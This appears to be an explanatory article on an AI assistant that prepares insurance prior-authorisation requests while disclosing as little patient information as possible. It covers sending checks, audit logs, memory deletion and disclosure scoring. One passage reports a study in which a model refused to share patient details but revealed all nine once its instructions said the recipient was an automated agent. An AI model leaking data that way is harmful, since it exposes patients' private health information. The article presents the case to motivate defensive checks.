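The assistant could write more vaguely that "a documented medical condition" prevented her from continuing. The insurer might accept this or ask which condition. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) notes that aggressive trimming can remove context that a competent recipient needs, and that the smallest sufficient disclosure is only as good as the list of needs used to define it. Here the list includes "medical reason" but doesn't specify how much detail the insurer expects.

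The doctor should make this decision. Whether depression prevented the patient from attending is a clinical question, and the assistant has no good way to predict what the insurer's reviewer will accept. The doctor could start with the vaguer wording and name the condition only if the insurer asks. If a delay would be harmful, naming it at once may be better. HIPAA does not require the patient's permission for a payment disclosure, but asking her is sensible because she will face the consequences of either choice.

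### Sending the request

Before sending, the software checks the insurer's address against the clinic's directory and ignores any address that appears only in a message. It applies the same limits whether a person or a program will read the request.

That second precaution matters because insurers may use agents of their own. In one example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), someone asked a model what information it had about a patient, and it refused, revealing none of nine personal details. When the researchers changed one sentence in its instructions to say that the recipient was an automated agent, it revealed all nine. This is a single exchange, but code that checks the outgoing message against a list of permitted facts would have blocked the disclosure whether the recipient was a person or an agent.

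### A demand for the whole chart

Suppose the insurer replies, "Please send the complete medical record." This is a non-routine request, so the clinic must review it individually, and it may rely on the insurer's judgement only if doing so is reasonable. The insurer's own criteria require recent, relevant notes, so the clinic has good reason to question the request.

To prepare the answer, the assistant can list each criterion beside the evidence the clinic has already sent and draft a question asking the insurer which criterion it considers unproven. A staff member decides whether to send the question, supply more notes or release the chart. If the insurer says it wants to rule out a recent scan of the same area, the clinic can send a list of the patient's spinal scans from the past three months.

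If a clinic's policy listed "prior authorisation" among the purposes that justify sending entire records, the insurer's demand for the entire record would be easy to grant. But the policy would be hard to defend, because the insurer's criteria for a lumbar MRI require only nine facts.

Better software could prevent some of these disputes. CMS says the proposed standard for attachments lets insurers specify exactly which data they want, so clinics don't have to gather and send more than necessary. However, Heath (2026) reports in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* that few insurers are ready to switch on their electronic prior authorisation systems by 1 January 2027. Many demands will probably still arrive as free text, where asking for everything is easier than asking for three documents.

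### The log and the assistant's memory

The software records every fact it sends, along with the source, the criterion that justified sending it and who approved it. It also records what the assistant read and withheld.

| Entry | Source | Reason | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent: treatment began on 5 October | Physiotherapist's record, first visit | Six-week rule | Rule |
| Sent: first and last sentences | Doctor's note, 24 November | Failed treatment, earlier imaging | Assistant, approved by staff |
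| Withheld: second and third sentences | Doctor's note, 24 November | No criterion needs them | Assistant, approved by staff |

The third entry points to the withheld sentences without copying them, so readers of the log do not learn about the depression. The reason in each entry is a published criterion because a reviewer can check a criterion against the note more easily than they can check a model's account of its own thinking.

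*Pramana* (2026) argues that the Security Rule's duty to record and examine system activity, at 45 CFR 164.312(b), is general enough to cover algorithmic decision aids. This log also records a reason for each fact, which that duty does not require. Lee and colleagues recommend recording the purpose and task for each of an agent's tool calls.

An assistant needs some memory while it works on a request. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a place to store notes because administrative tasks often exceeded what the agents could keep in view, but they often failed to write down details they needed later.

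But an assistant shouldn't carry memory over from one patient to the next. *CHI-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) had agents handle 25 prior authorisation cases in a single session, and GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 29.3% to 8.0%. The researchers inspected some sessions, including ones for other kinds of work, and found that agents typically had 21 cases open at once. The study does not report whether any patient's details appeared in another patient's request, but mixing cases creates that risk.

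In this design, each request gets its own session. The software deletes the assistant's working notes once the insurer has decided and the time for an appeal has passed. It has to delete every stored copy, including copies that users cannot see. The clinic keeps the request, the decision and the log in the patient's record. The assistant can keep what it has learned about the insurer's criteria, since that contains nothing about the patient.

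### Scoring the disclosure

Suppose a less careful assistant had pasted the doctor's whole note into the request and never opened the physiotherapist's record. It would have sent 12 facts, including four that weren't needed: the missed session, the depression, the sertraline and the separation. It would also have left out one needed fact, the date treatment began.

Two percentages describe the result. Precision is the share of what the assistant sent that was needed, and recall is the share of what was needed that it sent:

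precision = 8 / 12 = 67%

recall = 8 / 9 = 89%

Low precision indicates over-disclosure, and low recall indicates under-disclosure. The table compares this message with three others, assuming the whole chart contains 600 facts.

| Message | Facts sent | Needed facts included | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked excerpt and start date | 9 | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Whole note without the start date | 12 | 8 | 67% | 89% |
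| Whole chart | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 100% |
| "Low back pain, had physiotherapy" | 2 | 2 | 100% | 22% |

Although recall is 89%, the insurer cannot confirm six weeks of treatment without the start date, so it may refuse the scan. Precision also ignores how much each fact matters, giving the separation the same weight as an irrelevant blood pressure reading. If "depression improving on sertraline" counts as one fact instead of two, precision rises to 73% even though the message is the same. A clinic that uses these scores should also record whether the request succeeded and which sensitive facts it revealed unnecessarily.

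### What trials of prior authorisation measure

Published tests of agents on prior authorisation mainly measure whether they complete the work. Bedi and colleagues included 60 such tasks, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use tool, completed 38.3%. GPT-5.5 did best in Chen and colleagues' test, with 29.3%. When a second agent played the insurer, the pair completed none of 23 cases. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

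Neither study's main results include how much unnecessary information the agents sent. Bedi and colleagues checked whether agents attached the right documents, and found that many avoided downloading and uploading files. An agent would reveal little if it attached no documents, but the scan wouldn't be approved.

The closest test of disclosure is the insurance scenario in *Beyond Jailbreaking*, where the hospital's agent may share only the patient's name, age, gender, policy details, latest visit and current conditions. Depression is a current condition, so an agent could mention it unnecessarily and still pass. A better test for prior authorisation would allow only the facts needed to meet the insurer's criteria for the particular scan.

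### The patient's own assistant as sender

Suppose the clinic sent the note without the start date and the insurer refused the scan. The patient asks her own AI assistant to appeal. The assistant has her complete record, which she downloaded through a health app.

The insurer already has eight of the nine facts, so the appeal needs only enough detail to identify her case, plus the date treatment began and preferably the physiotherapist's record as proof. An assistant that wrote the appeal from scratch would repeat facts the insurer already has and might add new ones.

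The legal check at the start no longer applies, because HIPAA usually does not bind a patient's own assistant. The patient decides the purpose and how much to share. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because companies tend to define their purposes broadly, such as "improving services", while an agent can limit data to a task its user has authorised. But the agent still has to work out what data a request in ordinary language requires and keep unneeded data out of its own reasoning.

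Most of the other steps still apply. The assistant can read the insurer's criteria, open only the physiotherapy records and keep a log for the patient. The patient takes over the checks that clinic staff would have made. She knows better than they do which facts she wants to keep private, but she may not know which ones the insurer needs. The assistant should therefore show her the relevant criterion beside each fact.

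The physiotherapist's record might mention that she missed a session because of low mood. The assistant should point this out and offer to send only the page with the dates. If she prefers to send the whole record, perhaps because she thinks it will make her appeal more convincing, the assistant should send it.
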